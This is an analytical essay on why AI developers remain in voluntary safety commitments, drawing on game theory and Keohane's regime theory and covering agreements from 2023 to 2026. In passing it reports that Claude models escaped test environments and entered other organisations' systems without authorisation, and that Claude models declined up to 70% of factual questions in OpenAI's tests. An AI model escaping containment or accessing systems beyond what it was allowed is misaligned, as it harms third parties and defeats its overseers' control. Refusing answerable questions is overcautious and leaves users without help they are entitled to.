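# Why AI developers stay in voluntary safety commitments that turn out to be costly

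## What AI developers have promised, and what it means to stay

A voluntary safety commitment is a public promise by an AI developer to test, secure or hold back its systems in ways that no law requires. Since 2023 the leading developers have made several of these promises together, usually at the invitation of a government. Firms are free to join and to leave, so it is odd when one remains a signatory after the commitment proves more burdensome than it foresaw. If the promise was worth making only under the burden the firm expected, the firm should withdraw when that burden grows.

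AI developers may stay in these commitments partly because staying requires only that they remain signatories. A developer that stays may comply fully, comply partly, or persuade the other parties to ease the terms, and outsiders cannot tell which from the list of signatories. Why developers remain signatories is therefore a separate question from why, or whether, they keep doing what they promised. Evidence on the first question is much easier to find.

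### The main agreements

The first large agreement dates from July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the US government. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the promises, which cover red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, so that the developer finds its weaknesses first), the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and public reporting on what models can and cannot do. The companies intended the promises to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, so there was no fixed end date. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, count eight further signatories in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024, sixteen in all. They also fault the agreement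 for having no mechanism to monitor whether the companies kept their promises.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen firms made stronger promises. Each said it would publish its own safety framework and define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable. If a firm could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an unofficial archive copy of the text.

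The two newest agreements date from the autumn of 2026. On 29 September, six firms signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Each firm is to hire an outside auditor, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the deadline as 31 December 2026. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Six weeks after the accord, nine states and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the full text, which commits developers, among other things, to keep a means of shutting down their models, including during training.

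| Agreement | Date | Parties | Core promise | Check on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | US government; 7 firms, later 16 | Test models before release, protect weights, report capabilities and limits | None, according to Wang and colleagues |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | May 2024 | UK and South Korean governments; 16 firms at the launch | Publish a safety framework; withhold a model if its severe risks stay above the firm's own thresholds | The firms' own public reports |
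| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | July 2025 | European Commission; developers including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI | Follow agreed measures on transparency, copyright and severe risks, as a way to meet the EU AI Act | The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the Act |
| White House accord | September 2026 | US president; Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls on advanced models, with an internal team and a board committee to oversee them | An outside auditor for each firm |
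| Paris declaration | November 2026 | 9 states; 9 firms, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI | Disclose capabilities and known risks, keep the means to shut models down, share information on incidents | National authorities and independent evaluators; no body for the declaration itself |

Of the five commitments, only the European code is directly backed by a law, the AI Act, whose duties bind developers whether or not they sign. Signing the code is voluntary, but a firm that left it would still have to satisfy the regulator some other way.

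Even an unenforceable promise can acquire some legal weight. Peter Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, points out that courts judging negligence often look at what similar companies do. Once most developers keep a promise, a plaintiff can cite their conduct as evidence that a firm that dropped it was negligent. It is hard to say how much this worries the firms.

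### Agreements and a firm's own policy

Alongside these agreements, many developers publish their own rules on when they will test, restrict or halt a model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an early example, and Wildeford, writing from a Paris summit in February 2025, lists new or updated frameworks from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42. Unlike an agreement, a unilateral safety policy is something the firm can rewrite alone at any time.

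In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a US military AI project, Google announced that it would no longer develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Early in 2025 it removed the pledge, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape, as Wildeford recounts. Other companies had no say because they weren't party to the pledge. Loosening the terms of a joint agreement is harder, because a company must either persuade the other signatories to change the text or depart from it while they watch.

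The Seoul agreement makes it hard to say what counts as staying. The sixteen firms' shared promise is largely to have a policy, and each firm sets its own thresholds. The text also allows their approaches to "evolve", provided that they explain the changes in public. A firm could therefore raise its threshold for intolerable risk, publish its reasons, and remain a signatory in good standing. It could do this in good faith, since nobody yet knows how to measure these risks well and a threshold set in 2024 may have been wrong. But an outsider who sees only the new version, without a log of what changed and why, cannot easily tell whether the firm corrected a mistake or weakened its commitment.

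A rewritten policy is therefore poor evidence of whether a firm has stayed in its commitments. Counting every rewrite as an exit would overstate how often firms leave, but rewrites can't be ignored either, since that would overstate how much the agreements still bind.

### When the cost arrives

A costly surprise is a cost of keeping a commitment that the firm did not foresee when it made it. The wages of a red team do not qualify, since a firm that promises red-teaming knows that it will have to pay for some. What the team finds may well qualify. Such costs have four main sources:

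- A test result can delay a release. A Seoul signatory that cannot get a model's risks below its thresholds has promised not to deploy it, however much the training cost.
- An accident can show that adequate controls are dearer than they looked. Infosecurity Magazine counts four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from test environments, and mentions testing incidents at Meta and OpenAI too.
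- A rival's move can raise the price of waiting. In January 2025 DeepSeek, until then a little-known Chinese start-up, released one of the world's best open-source models, an event that prompted Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, to compare what the two countries' developers had promised.
- A change of government policy can alter the bargain. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025 and in June 2026 set up a voluntary federal review of new models, a reversal that PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) traces. The review can take up to a month before a release, according to Newsday (2026).

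A month before releasing its model, DeepSeek had joined sixteen other Chinese companies in a set of commitments. According to Singer's comparison, these resemble the Seoul text on red-teaming and transparency but put less weight on red lines. Seoul signatories therefore faced a competitor with somewhat looser promises, rather than one with none. Wang and colleagues note that the 2023 commitments stayed in place when Trump revoked the earlier order. The signatories still had their commitments, while developers that had never signed no longer faced a set of federal requirements.

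Whether a cost was a surprise also depends on what the firm expected when it signed, which outsiders rarely know. A company that complains of an unforeseen burden may have foreseen it and hoped it would not arise.

A firm whose commitment becomes costly has four options. It can keep the commitment by delaying the release or paying for the extra safeguards, and accept the lost sales. It can get the terms rewritten, as happened when the White House brought in its second group of firms in September 2023 and changed the scope from models more powerful than the whole industry's frontier to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. That change probably widened the duties of firms behind the frontier, whereas a firm under pressure would ask for narrower ones. The firm can also break the terms quietly while remaining a signatory. Or it can leave openly, which Wildeford expects to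 have minimal immediate repercussions, and possibly none if governments and the public are not paying attention.

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) supplied the usual names for two of these, "exit" for leaving and "voice" for pressing for change from inside. Quietly breaking a commitment fits neither word and is the hardest response for outsiders to establish. At the Bletchley summit in Britain in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the British government's testers that access. This could have been defection, in which a firm breaks the terms while others keep them, or equally a slow negotiation over details left unsettled at the summit. Wang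 and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they scored firms on their public documents. They gave no credit to a firm with no document, but acknowledge that it may have kept its promise and published nothing.

### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

The usual argument for expecting firms to defect comes from game theory, and its simplest form is the prisoner's dilemma. Two developers have signed the same agreement, and each decides once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to keep or break it. The payoffs are in arbitrary units, with firm A's first in each pair.

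| | Firm B keeps the terms | Firm B breaks the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps the terms | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Firm A breaks the terms | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the terms, A gets 3 by keeping them and 5 by breaking them. If B breaks them, A gets 0 by keeping them and 1 by breaking them. A does better by breaking the terms in both cases, and B can reason the same way, so both firms break them and get 1 each, although each would have had 3 if both had kept them. The result depends only on the order of the four numbers, so 50, 3, 2 and 0 would also produce it.

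Wildeford writes that if every AI company sticks to strong safety practices, all of them gain from lower risk and lasting public trust. But a company that skips those practices while the others keep them moves faster, spends less, and may capture market share or a technical lead. He concludes that binding rules will probably have to replace the voluntary ones, much as labour laws stop employers from undercutting one another on worker protection.

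A bad surprise makes breaking the terms more tempting in this game, but it does not change A's best choice. Suppose a bad test result lowers A's payoff from keeping the terms by one unit, from 3 to 2 if B also keeps them and from 0 to −1 if B does not. A's gain from breaking them then grows from 2 to 3 in the first case and from 1 to 2 in the second. Breaking them was already A's best choice, so in a one-shot game with these payoffs A would have done so on the first day, even without the surprise. If a firm did keep a burdensome promise until the surprise, it had a reason outside the game, and the question is whether that reason is still strong enough afterward.

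The prisoner's dilemma also leaves out the act of signing. In the game, a firm that breaks the terms gets the same payoff whether it withdraws or stays silent, so if withdrawing is even slightly embarrassing, it will stay silent. The game therefore bears on whether firms break their commitments, but hardly at all on whether they formally withdraw.

There are three possible explanations for what the game leaves out. The first is that membership benefits a developer more than any single episode harms it, because each developer's results depend on what the others do and each knows too little about the others' conduct to manage well without the agreement. The second is that the promises require little, either because the terms roughly match what the firms would have done anyway or because nobody checks, so staying poses no dilemma. The third is that firms stay only while their rivals do, as players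 in a game may do when they expect to face each other again.

The three explanations predict different behavior once a commitment becomes costly. If membership is valuable in itself, a firm should stay and keep its promises, even at a real loss. If the promises demand little, it should remain a member in name and do as little as it can. If staying depends on what rivals do, the size of the cost should matter less than whether another firm has already cheated or left.

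## How interdependence keeps members in an agreement

Two developers in a safety agreement also sell to the same companies and ministries, deal with the same government testers and regulators, and share the blame when one of them causes a scandal. The prisoner's dilemma leaves out these other dealings. The first explanation of why firms stay is mainly that walking away from an agreement may hurt them in these dealings.

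The argument comes from international relations. In *After Hegemony*, the political scientist Robert Keohane (1984) asked why governments keep to burdensome rules on trade, money and energy when no higher authority enforces them. He was answering the Realists, who hold that states pursue their own wealth and power, and who tend to conclude that cooperation is rare unless a dominant state organises it. For the sake of argument, Keohane accepted that governments are selfish and rational, and set out to show that they would still have reasons to cooperate.

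He wanted to explain why governments act against what he called myopic self-interest, which means choosing the action with the highest expected value on one issue while ignoring its effects on all others. For some years before it broke them in August 1971, the United States followed international monetary rules that limited its freedom of action. When it wanted to protect its manufacturers, it mostly negotiated "voluntary" export limits with supplier countries. Import quotas would have been simpler and would have captured more money, but they would have clashed with GATT, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. Imports often kept growing through loopholes in the export limits, so the government gave up some of the protection it wanted by respecting even the letter of GATT.

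Keohane also considered agreements that could prove unexpectedly costly. Members of the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries set up in the 1970s, promise to share oil in an emergency according to a formula. They can guess which members would have oil to give, but not how much those members would have to hand over. He concluded that selfish governments can have good reason to keep such agreements "even when they turn out poorly".

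### Linkage between issues

This argument depends mainly on links between issues. In Keohane's example, a government's nut and bolt makers want protection from imports. If nuts and bolts were the only issue, the government would benefit from imposing a quota. But it also wants other countries to open their markets to its semiconductors, and they will be less willing to do so if it has just broken the trade rules. It therefore refuses the quota, which it would have granted if doing so didn't cause trouble on other issues.

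He makes the same point with the story that gave the prisoner's dilemma its name, in which the police offer each of two suspects his freedom if he alone confesses. If both suspects belong to the Mafia, a man who confesses can expect to be murdered in prison or on his release. Silence is then the best choice for each of them, even if neither is loyal or honourable, because the organisation they both belong to punishes confession.

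Something similar can happen to the two developers in the earlier game. Firm A got 3 from keeping the terms if firm B kept them too, and 0 if B broke them. Breaking them gave A 5 or 1. Suppose that breaking the terms also loses A 4 units in its other dealings. A now gets 1 from breaking them if B keeps them and −3 if B does not, so A does better by keeping them in both cases. If a bad test result then lowers the value of keeping the terms by one unit, A gets 2 or −1 from keeping them, which is still more than 1 or −3, so it keeps them.

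The relationships that discourage an AI developer from leaving a commitment would mainly be those with customers and governments. A bank that buys models from two developers will negotiate with both again, and its lawyers can ask why one of them dropped a testing commitment. A government body that tested a developer's last model will probably want to test the next one. A developer also has an interest in staying on good terms with the officials who run the American review of new models. The European code of practice comes closest to a formal link, because a firm that left it would still answer to the same regulator.

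The strength of these ties is hard to judge. The bank may care more about price and performance than about red-teaming, and may even prefer the supplier that releases early. Keohane himself argues that governments find it easier to trade one issue against another when the same officials handle both. When different departments are in charge, the one that would lose from the trade resists it. A ministry that buys a developer's models may be separate from the body that tests them. If its procurement officer turned down the best model to punish a broken promise on testing, the ministry would bear the loss while the testing body benefited.

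### Why a standing agreement is worth something

Linkage discourages firms from leaving an agreement, but it does not explain why they would want a general agreement when they could settle each problem as it arose. Keohane took his answer from a puzzle in economics. In it, soot from a paint factory dirties the washing at a laundry next door. The laundry could move its drying indoors for $20,000, and the factory could stop the soot for $10,000. The economist Ronald Coase argued that the two would settle on the cheaper remedy whichever of them had the law on its side. If the factory had a right to pollute, the laundry would pay it between $10,000 and $20,000 to stop.

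Coase's result requires clear legal liability, full information and no transaction costs. Governments have none of these when they deal with one another, so they can miss bargains that would leave everyone better off. An agreement that provides a meeting place, settled procedures and reliable information makes later bargains easier to reach. AI developers do have courts and contracts, but these don't settle what counts as an adequate test for a dangerous capability, or whom to call when a model gets into another company's systems. A standing agreement could save developers from arguing over these questions each time.

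The saving grows with the number of matters that tie the parties together. *The Demand for International Regimes* (Keohane, 1982) uses "issue density" to mean the number and importance of the issues that arise within a policy area. ("Regime" is Keohane's word for the principles, norms, rules and procedures around which members' expectations converge.) Separate deals are adequate when density is low, because they rarely interfere with one another, but when density is high each deal interferes with others. For example, cutting industrial tariffs may hurt a country unless other countries cut their agricultural tariffs.

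Common rules reduce the number of comparisons needed to check deals for conflicts. Ten separate deals make 45 pairs, and the deals in any pair might conflict. If one set of rules covers all ten, the parties need only compare each deal with the rules, which takes ten comparisons. With twenty deals, common rules reduce the number from 190 to 20.

Issue density among AI developers has probably risen since 2023. The agreements of autumn 2026 added issues such as audits and incident reports to the earlier promises on testing, and these issues overlap. An auditor needs to know what counts as an incident, and an incident may reveal that a test was inadequate. Keohane warns that density is difficult to measure because nobody can say precisely where a policy area ends. Density can also make agreement harder to reach, as it did in the Law of the Sea negotiations of the 1970s, where too many issues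 were linked. More links between issues may therefore make an existing agreement more valuable but a new one harder to negotiate.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer discovers that keeping its promise would delay a release, at a cost of 200. The figures here are invented, and the unit could be millions of dollars. Membership brings the firm benefits worth 15 a year forever, starting next year. The firm discounts the future at 10% a year, so 110 next year is worth 100 to it today, and the benefits of membership are worth 15 ÷ 0.10, or 150. Leaving saves the firm 200 and loses it 150, so it leaves and is 50 better off.

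Now suppose that leaving would also cost the firm 10 a year in linked dealings, because some customers and government testers would become harder to deal with. It would lose 25 a year in total, worth 250 today. The delay still costs 200, so leaving would make the firm 50 worse off, and it stays. Any linked loss above 5 a year would keep it in.

Besides delaying the release or leaving the agreement, the firm could release the model, say nothing and remain a signatory. If the others were certain to find out, and treated the breach as they would an exit, it would again lose 250. But if the chance of discovery were one half, the expected loss would be 125, less than it would lose by delaying. With these numbers, the firm keeps its promise only if the chance of discovery is above 80%. The linked dealings give it a strong reason to remain a member, but they give it a reason to keep its promise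 only as far as others can detect a breach.

### Retaliation, precedent and reputation

Keohane had little faith in retaliation by other members, the obvious source of the linked losses in the example. GATT allowed members to retaliate against a country that broke its rules, but when he wrote, they had used the provisions only once, and without effect. Retaliation also harms the country that carries it out, so if a violation harms each of the other members only a little, none of them has much reason to retaliate, even when the total harm is large.

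Developers probably find it harder than governments to retaliate against a member that breaks the agreement. They could stop sharing safety research or incident reports with the offender, but they would also lose whatever the offender had been sharing with them. A joint boycott might conflict with competition law. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists antitrust law among the obstacles to developers coordinating on safety. Governments can retaliate through procurement or closer scrutiny, if they are willing to accept the losses.

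A member might also keep the rules because it fears setting a bad precedent. If it breaks them, others may follow, weakening the agreement for everyone. Keohane calls this fear "a weak reed to lean on", because a selfish member weighs its gain against only its own share of the damage. Suppose that a breach gains a firm 40 and does 300 of damage, split equally among all members (these figures are invented too). Among sixteen firms, the number that launched the Seoul commitments, the offender's share is about 19, so it breaks the rules. Among six, the number that signed the White House accord, its share is 50, so it complies. Fear of precedent may therefore matter more in a small agreement. But the calculation includes only harm to members, and if safety practices weaken, much of the harm may fall on the public.

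Keohane puts more weight on reputation, because a damaged reputation harms the particular member that breaks its word. Governments decide whom to make agreements with, and on what terms, by judging who is likely to keep a promise. He compares this with societies that have no state. The anthropologist Elizabeth Colson wrote that in such societies the one public crime was often being a bad character. People cared about what someone had done mainly because it helped them predict what that person would do next.

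Reputation helps keep members in an agreement only if they expect to go on dealing with one another, watch one another's conduct, and trust an offender less afterwards. Keohane adds, following the legal scholar Philip Heymann, that this incentive fails when an offender can act in secret. AI developers expect to go on dealing with governments and large customers. Watching one another is much harder, because outsiders often cannot tell whether a firm ran a promised test or what it did with the result.

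### When one firm's accident hurts them all

Developers also share a reputation. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI and favours compulsory insurance for developers, argues that customers can often judge an industry more easily than one firm's products, so a catastrophe at one developer would damage the others too. He compares AI with nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the public and regulators turned against the whole American industry. The American plant owners realised they were, in a phrase Trout quotes, "hostages of each other", and they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants.

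Trout expects the fear of a shared disaster to push a selfish firm towards leaving a safety agreement, even though it looks like a powerful reason to stay. A careless firm benefits from the reputation its more careful competitors have earned, and if it causes an accident, they bear much of the damage. Each developer thus has a strong reason to want the others to stay in the agreement and a weaker reason to stay in it itself. The fear of a shared disaster can keep a particular firm in the agreement only if the others can make it worse off for leaving, which again requires someone to retaliate.

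The history of the nuclear industry suggests that firms can be slow to act on such ties. From 1975, American law required every plant operator to help pay for a major accident at any other operator's plant, but according to Trout, the operators created no effective body to regulate themselves until after Three Mile Island. The pressure that followed sometimes discouraged openness. When the owner of the damaged plant sued the manufacturer, embarrassing facts about both companies began to come out, and other plant owners pressed for a settlement to prevent further public damage. If AI developers police one another mainly to protect the industry's reputation, they may sometimes keep quiet rather than give an honest account of what went wrong.

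Trout acknowledged that he had no direct evidence on how a severe accident would affect AI developers, because none had happened. He wrote this in December 2025, before Claude models got into other organisations' systems.

### Why agreements are easier to keep than to make

The reasons for staying given so far depend on what other parties would do to a firm that left. Keohane also argues that international agreements are hard to create, which would be a reason to stay in one even if it had no links to anything else. GATT and the International Monetary Fund needed a dominant state, the United States, to organise them, and the International Energy Agency needed a sudden crisis. A dissatisfied member should therefore compare its agreement with the realistic alternative, which may be no agreement at all.

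Sunk costs strengthen the case for staying, though indirectly. A sunk cost is one a firm has already paid and cannot recover, so a rational firm ignores it when deciding what to do next. But the spending may have bought something that still works. Keohane, drawing on the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, argues that such a resource makes the old way of doing things cheaper. The firm will change course only if the new way is better by more than the resource is worth.

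A developer that has kept its commitments for three years has probably built an evaluation team, written a safety framework and got to know the government's testers. If it left the agreement, it could keep the team and the framework. It would lose only what depends on other people, such as the working relationship with the testers and a voice in how the terms change. Sunk costs may therefore be a better explanation for why firms continue their safety practices than for why they remain signatories.

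Keohane found a more formal version of the argument in work on oligopoly, a market that a few large firms dominate. Williamson (1965), in *A Dynamic Theory of Interfirm Behavior*, modelled such a group by assuming that firms that communicate more are more likely to stick to the group's goals, and that past cooperation makes further cooperation more likely. The model has two stable levels of cooperation, one high and one low. Conditions must be much better to move the group up to the high level than to keep it there, and much worse to push it back down than to keep it down.

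To illustrate with invented numbers again, suppose a score from 0 to 10 measures how favorable conditions are for cooperation. Firms start cooperating only when the score reaches 7, and they continue until it falls below 3. At a score of 5, whether they cooperate depends on whether they were already doing so. If firms are cooperating at 8, a costly surprise that lowers the score to 4 doesn't stop them. A much smaller drop from 4 to 2 ends their cooperation, and they don't resume when the score recovers to 5.

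If AI developers behave like this, exits should be rare for long periods, then happen close together and be hard to reverse. The fact that everyone has stayed so far would also be weak evidence of how safe the agreement is, since a group at 3.5 looks the same from outside as a group at 8.

Unless such a collapse occurs, Keohane expects dissatisfied members to press for different terms instead of leaving, so agreements "tend to evolve rather than to die". The Seoul commitments make this particularly easy because each firm can revise its own thresholds. The other reasons to stay matter less when a firm can, on its own, reduce the burden of staying.

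### From states to firms

Keohane drew on the theory of oligopoly, which is a good reason to think that his argument can be applied to companies. He compared international agreements to the "quasi-agreements" that the economist William Fellner had described among oligopolists. No court will enforce these, but they still give each firm a fair idea of what the others will do. He also thought cooperation was easier among a few participants who watch and respond to one another, and only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI models.

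In one of his own cases, the members are companies. In 1928, a small number of international oil firms agreed on rules for where they could produce oil and how they should market it. Their rule against cutting prices survived the Second World War, more as a habit than as a formal agreement. The arrangement had collapsed by the later 1960s, after the governments of oil-producing countries became more assertive and independent companies entered the international market. AI developers face new entrants too, as DeepSeek's release in January 2025 showed. They also have a weaker incentive to stay in an agreement, because restricting competition directly raised the oil firms' profits, while a safety agreement offers a less certain return, much of it in accidents that do not happen.

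A more serious difficulty is that companies can disappear. States rarely do, as Keohane points out, so a government can expect to need its reputation for the foreseeable future. Trout notes that many AI developers are start-ups with enormous losses, and that one that stalls is likely to close or be forced into a sale. In the worked example, membership and the linked dealings were together worth 250. If the firm also has a one in twenty chance of disappearing each year, that value falls to about 158. The delay still costs 200, so the firm leaves. A race in which firms care less about later gains would have the same effect.

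The argument probably fits Google, Microsoft and Amazon better than a young company with one product, because the large firms expect to be around in twenty years and a broken promise on AI could hurt their other lines of business. A start-up that sells mainly to governments or banks might be an exception, since much of its income would depend on a few customers' trust.

### Unequal power and the benefit of hindsight

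Some apparent mutual benefit may be pressure from a stronger party. Keohane warns that a government can join an agreement "voluntarily" after a more powerful one has made refusal more damaging. During and just after the Second World War, the United States controlled the level of Britain's financial reserves and increased its own control over Middle Eastern oil. Both steps made Britain more dependent on American goodwill, which made it harder to resist American plans for trade and money. Britain still had a choice, but some of those who accepted the American terms regarded them as a necessary sacrifice.

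The White House is in a somewhat similar position with the firms that signed its accord. The federal government buys AI systems, reviews new models and could support stricter laws. The 10 a year in linked dealings might therefore be a loss that a firm fears the government will impose, rather than a benefit that the members create for one another. The sum is the same in both cases, but only the mutual benefit would last if the government lost interest.

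The 2023 commitments offer a partial test, because they survived the change of administration in January 2025. This fits Keohane's argument that trade and monetary agreements could outlast the American dominance that had produced them. But firms would also have stayed if the commitments required so little that they had no reason to leave.

Keohane himself raises the further problem of hindsight. His explanation is functional, meaning that it explains an institution by its useful effects. Observers generally come up with such explanations after the institution already exists, so an agreement that arose by accident, or for show, can look as if someone designed it to solve a problem.

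He sees two ways to guard against this mistake. One is to show that institutions without the useful effects die out, as inefficient firms do in a competitive market. He could not use this argument because states rarely disappear. It may not work for companies either, because in a race for customers the firms that fail could well be the ones that kept expensive promises. The other way, which he relied on, is to show that the parties foresaw the effects and acted because of them. In E-IR's *Interview*, he defends a milder form of this assumption, a "rebuttable presumption" that people use the information they have to get what they want, though they often make mistakes.

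Applying this explanation to AI developers would require evidence that firms expected these benefits from membership, and that the benefits influenced them when a commitment became costly. None of the works discussed here tests this. Keohane's cases are mostly about governments, and Trout reasons from the nuclear industry. A proper test would compare developers that faced similar costs but had different ties, to see whether those with more government contracts and more shared customers stayed longer and complied more fully. It would also need to check whether customers or testers treated a developer differently after it broke a promise. If they did not, the linked loss in the example is zero and the firm leaves.

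## How scarce information keeps members in an agreement

A developer might stay in a safety agreement because of what it doesn't know, even if no customer or government tester would treat it worse for leaving. It cannot see inside its rivals' laboratories and can only guess how burdensome the agreement will be next year, and it might know even less if it left.

### What a firm learns as a member

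The economist George Akerlof described the underlying problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), a paper about used cars. Suppose half the cars on sale are good and half are bad cars, or lemons. A good car is worth $10,000 to its owner and $12,000 to a buyer. A lemon is worth $4,000 to its owner and $5,000 to a buyer. Owners know which kind they have but buyers cannot tell, so the most a buyer will offer is the average value, $8,500. No owner will sell a good car for that, so only lemons are left. Once buyers realize this, they offer no more than $5,000. Good cars go unsold, even though each sale would have benefited both sides.

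Keohane applied this to promises between governments. A government about to sign an agreement wants to know whether its partner will follow the spirit of the terms and take its share of the burden if conditions worsen. The partner knows far more about this, a gap called asymmetric information. A government that cannot close the gap will discount even a sincere promise. Used-car dealers with a good local reputation partly solve Akerlof's problem. Keohane thought a standing agreement could do something similar for governments, because it gives them a standard to judge one another by and brings their officials into regular contact. Some of those officials end up seeing one another's supposedly confidential papers.

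He concluded that a government finds it easier to convince others that it means what it promises when they can see what it is doing, so the leaks American officials often complained about could make their government's promises more credible. A developer that publishes its test results and lets outsiders check them should have the same advantage over a secretive one.

For this to keep a developer in an agreement through a costly surprise, membership has to provide information that the developer would lose by leaving. The best place to look for it is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025 all six signed an agreement to share information about the risks of their most advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing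 Agreement* lists three kinds of information:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards)
- threats, meaning attempts to steal or tamper with models, and who may be behind them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in developing biological weapons or attacking computer networks

Sharing is voluntary, and only member firms could take part at first. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, such as improving their tests or safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*.

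The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that these helped the firms make their models safer. It gives no count of the exchanges and describes no particular case. An outsider cannot tell whether all six firms contribute or whether two of them supply most of the material. Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, described the channel to Congress as private. There are good reasons for this, since a public collection of working jailbreaks would mostly help attackers, but it means that the evidence for the channel's value comes from the organisation that runs it.

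A firm that left the Frontier Model Forum could still read much of its work. The Forum's *Publications* lists 18 public issue briefs from between October 2023 and July 2026, on subjects from red-teaming to the security of AI agents. The firm would lose access to the private channel, but even that may become less exclusive, because the Forum plans to try sharing with developers that are not members. This would probably be good for safety, though it would also weaken one of the reasons to be a member.

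Members are also likely to benefit unequally from shared information. Keohane noticed that when states share research, the weak ones have the most to gain and the least to contribute, but the project fails without the strong ones. Among developers, a firm with a small security team may learn a lot from a rival's list of jailbreaks, while the rival learns little in return. If so, information is a weaker reason to stay for the firms whose departure would do the most damage.

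### What members still cannot see

The Forum's channel also has a commercial use. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using it to catch companies, mainly Chinese, that trained cheaper models on American models' answers, a practice called adversarial distillation. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* cites an estimate by US officials that unauthorised copying costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. Catching the copying is partly a safety matter, because the copies may lack safeguards. Still, a firm could value the Forum for protecting its revenue and care little about the safety commitments it has made elsewhere.

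Even this sharing was limited, because the firms were unsure what antitrust law allowed them to tell one another. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former American antitrust officials doubt that developers need an exemption to cooperate on safety. A 2014 policy statement already treats well-designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats as unlikely to raise antitrust problems. The statement may not cover coordination on how fast firms develop AI, what their systems can do, or when they release them.

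Legal risk complicates the argument from scarce information. To learn whether a rival really held back a model after a bad test, a developer would need information about the timing of a release, which is close to what competitors are not supposed to discuss. Firms can share news about attackers fairly safely, but sharing news about their own restraint is legally riskier. The Forum's channel may therefore make membership useful while doing little about the lemons problem, in which a firm cannot tell a careful rival from a careless one.

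A firm may also keep quiet to protect itself. The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing information quickly loses its value if participants fear that it will expose them to regulators, lawsuits or competitors. Other developers would learn from a report of a near miss, but a company's lawyers would prefer not to have one in writing.

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI directly tested the safety of each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and they published the results in August. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models. It judged the reasoning model o3 to be at least as well behaved overall as its own models, but found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and reported that the models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy. Between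 the tests and the publication, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, alleging a breach of its terms of service, but told Wired that access for safety evaluations would continue.

The exercise is encouraging evidence that rivals can inspect one another, even during a commercial quarrel. It is weaker evidence that they need a larger agreement to do so, because two companies arranged it themselves and then published the results. It also covered models already on the market. The most burdensome promises concern unreleased models, and neither company learned from these tests what the other would do with one.

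### Bad luck or cheating

When a firm cannot observe its rivals directly, it has to judge them by results that depend partly on luck. The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter studied this problem in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). In their model, the members of a cartel agree to limit production to keep the price high. Members cannot see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which may fall because someone has cheated or because demand was weak.

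In Green and Porter's model, the firms in a cartel choose a trigger price. When the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods and then resume cooperating. They can't ignore every fall in price, because then each firm could cheat safely, but if they abandoned the cartel at the first fall, a single bad season would end it. With the right trigger and length of punishment, no firm gains from cheating. Price wars still break out from time to time, and the firms have to go through with them even though each can work out that the cause was weak demand, because otherwise cheating would be profitable.

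AI developers have to interpret ambiguous signals, such as the slow start to pre-release testing in Britain, though their agreements have no obvious equivalent to a fixed-length price war.

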